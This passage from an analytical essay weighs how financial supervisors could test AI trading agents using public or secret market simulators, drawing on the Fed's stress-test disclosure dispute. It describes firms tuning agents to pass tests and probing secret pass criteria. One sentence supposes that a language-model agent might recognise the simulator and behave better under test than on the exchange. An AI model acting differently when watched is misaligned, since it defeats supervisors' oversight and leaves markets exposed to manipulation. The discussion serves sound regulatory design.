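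The FCA works more directly with individual firms. According to The Legal 500, the FCA published its first examples of good and poor practice from firms' AI testing with the regulator in October, mainly covering consumers, governance and resilience. A programme like this could show the FCA how firms test agents, but it doesn't certify the agents.

### The Foresight proposals

The idea that authorities should simulate markets is older than today's AI. The UK government's Foresight project studied computer trading after the 2010 flash crash and published its final report, *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*, in 2012. In a background paper for the project, Dave Cliff of the University of Bristol and Linda Northrop of Carnegie Mellon University argued that global markets had become a single enormous system that nobody had designed as a whole. They wanted authorities to develop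 the ability to simulate financial markets and find out how they might fail, as engineers in other fields do with complex systems.

The final report also recommended accurate, synchronised timestamps across markets and software for the automated analysis of extreme events. A reference simulator would need both. If two exchanges' clocks differ by 10 milliseconds, a tester can't tell whether a trader on one was reacting to an order on the other. The project was sceptical of making firms notify regulators of their algorithms, because it expected this to cost a lot and bring little benefit.

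Cliff and Northrop's proposal, much like Project Logos, concerned failures of the whole system. A simulator built for that purpose could later test single agents, but it would have to model realistic responses to resting orders, which a study of crashes mostly doesn't need.

### Publishing the simulator or keeping it secret

If a supervisor ran a reference simulator, firms would want to see how it works. The US Federal Reserve has had a similar dispute over disclosing the models behind its annual stress test of banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The models estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps set how much capital the bank must hold. For years, the Fed published the recession scenarios and a general description of the models, but not their full details.

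The largest banks had long wanted details of the Fed's stress test models, complaining that the opaque models led to volatile and sometimes unjust results (Hintze, 2026). A bank whose capital requirement rose couldn't easily tell whether its loans had become riskier or the Fed's model had changed. In 2024 several business groups sued, claiming that the secrecy broke the law on how agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. The Fed committed to more disclosure, saying this was an effort to avoid litigation, as quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*.

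In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 to put its stress-test models, its method of designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios out for public comment. Michael Barr, its former vice chair for supervision, voted against. On 4 February 2026 the board settled the 2026 scenarios but kept banks' existing stress-related capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could revise the models in response to comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). The comment period on the models ran until 21 February. The banks have therefore won most of the argument about disclosure, though the revised models don't yet determine their capital requirements.

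When the Fed expanded its disclosures in 2019, it still withheld the full models because banks could use them to change their results without changing their risks. For example, if the published model assumes a 5% loss on one type of loan and 8% on another, but both would lose 8%, a bank that moves $10 billion from the second type to the first cuts its estimated losses by $300 million without becoming safer. The Fed also worried that banks would copy its models and stop looking for risks that those models missed.

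Tuning would be much easier for a trading firm than for a bank, which has to change its actual loans. The firm can run a published simulator a million times and pay only for the computing. Some of the benefit would come from luck, since a firm that privately tries enough manipulative versions of its agent will eventually find one that passes. The supervisor can largely remove this advantage by using new random numbers in the official test, which a merely lucky version would probably fail.

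Rerunning the test with new random numbers doesn't help if the firm has found a fault in the simulator. If the published background traders never react to orders more than three ticks from the best price, the firm can expect false bids at four ticks to look harmless in the simulator, whatever their effect on the exchange. A firm can also train an agent against a known pass criterion until its conduct no longer looks like manipulation. If the agent is built on a language model, the simulator's published code and documentation might be in the model's training text, and an agent that recognises the simulator might behave better in it than on the exchange.

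A secret simulator makes all of this harder, but its faults last longer because outside researchers can't find them. If its price-impact formula allows a profitable round trip, capable agents will find it and fail the test, and their owners can't show that the simulator was to blame. Lee needed a published formula to construct the 129-stage round trip that simpler checks miss.

Firms can also work out a secret criterion by submitting agents repeatedly. Suppose the test fails an agent whose false bids exceed some number of shares between 0 and 2,000. A firm can submit an agent that bids for 1,000, and the verdict halves the range. After five submissions chosen this way, the firm knows the limit to within 63 shares. To prevent this, a supervisor would have to limit attempts or keep changing the test. The Fed's experience also suggests that courts and lobbying may eventually force a secret test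 into the open if enough money depends on it, so a supervisor would be wise to design one that still works after publication.

### One simulator, one blind spot

Suppose ten firms have agents that would bang the close, and each simulator has a 40% chance of lacking the feature needed to reveal this. If each firm uses a different simulator and the gaps are independent, about four of the ten agents pass on average, and the chance that all ten pass is about 0.01%. If they all use the same simulator, the average is still four, but there is a 40% chance that all ten pass. The supervisor also gets no warning, because there are no results from another simulator to compare.

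For decades, academics have compared trading algorithms in simple simulators, including the Bristol Stock Exchange, an open-source program that Cliff wrote. In *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020), Michael Rollins and Cliff modified that program so that traders acted at the same time instead of taking turns, and the ranking of well-known algorithms changed. If a regulator had adopted the original program, every firm would have received the same misleading ranking.

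Separate simulators can also share faults, as the generators in the LOB-Impact Benchmark did. Firms that build their own may all start from ABIDES or buy the same recorded data, so it is optimistic to treat the simulators as independent, as the example does.

A supervisor could maintain two different kinds of reference simulator, such as one with hand-built background agents and one learned from order data, and require agents to pass in both. If each simulator has a 40% chance of missing the conduct and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 16%. Requiring two passes would also fail more honest agents. If each simulator wrongly fails 5% of them, about 10% would fail at least one, so firms would need a way to challenge a single failure.

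### An open engine with undisclosed scenarios

A mixed design would make public how the simulator works but keep the particular test markets secret. The public part would include the matching engine, the types of background agent, the formulas for price impact and the range of every parameter. The supervisor would keep the exact parameter values, the mixture of traders, the recorded days and the random numbers secret, and would draw them afresh for each test.

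The Fed's old stress-test arrangement was the reverse, with known scenarios and hidden models. The mixed design, with a public engine and hidden scenarios, suits trading agents better because anyone can check the engine for free profits or missing price responses. A firm can still train its agent across the published ranges, but an agent that trades honestly across all of them is roughly what the supervisor wants. Similarly, the new rules for self-parking cars let the approval authority ask for scenarios the manufacturer didn't choose.

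To let firms contest a result, the supervisor could publish each quarter's scenarios after the quarter ends. A firm whose agent failed would receive the full log and could rerun the episode in the open engine. If the agent had been exploiting a fault in the engine, everyone could see it and the supervisor would correct it. The supervisor would need a steady supply of new scenarios, and firms could still exploit any fault they found first and did not report.

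The supervisor could maintain the simulator's engine and fit it to exchange data that show who placed each order. Accredited companies would run the tests, and the supervisor would assign these companies to firms and pay them from a common fund. If all this cost €5 million a year and firms contributed in proportion to their trading, a firm with 0.1% of the trading would pay €5,000. Firms would still use their own simulators for development, where they can try things they don't want anyone else to see.

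The supervisor would also have to check the testers, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they remeasured the pollution. The supervisor could submit scripted spoofers under the names of ordinary firms and see how many each tester passes. If one tester passes 12 of 20 and the others pass two or three, that tester is either careless or too eager to please its clients.
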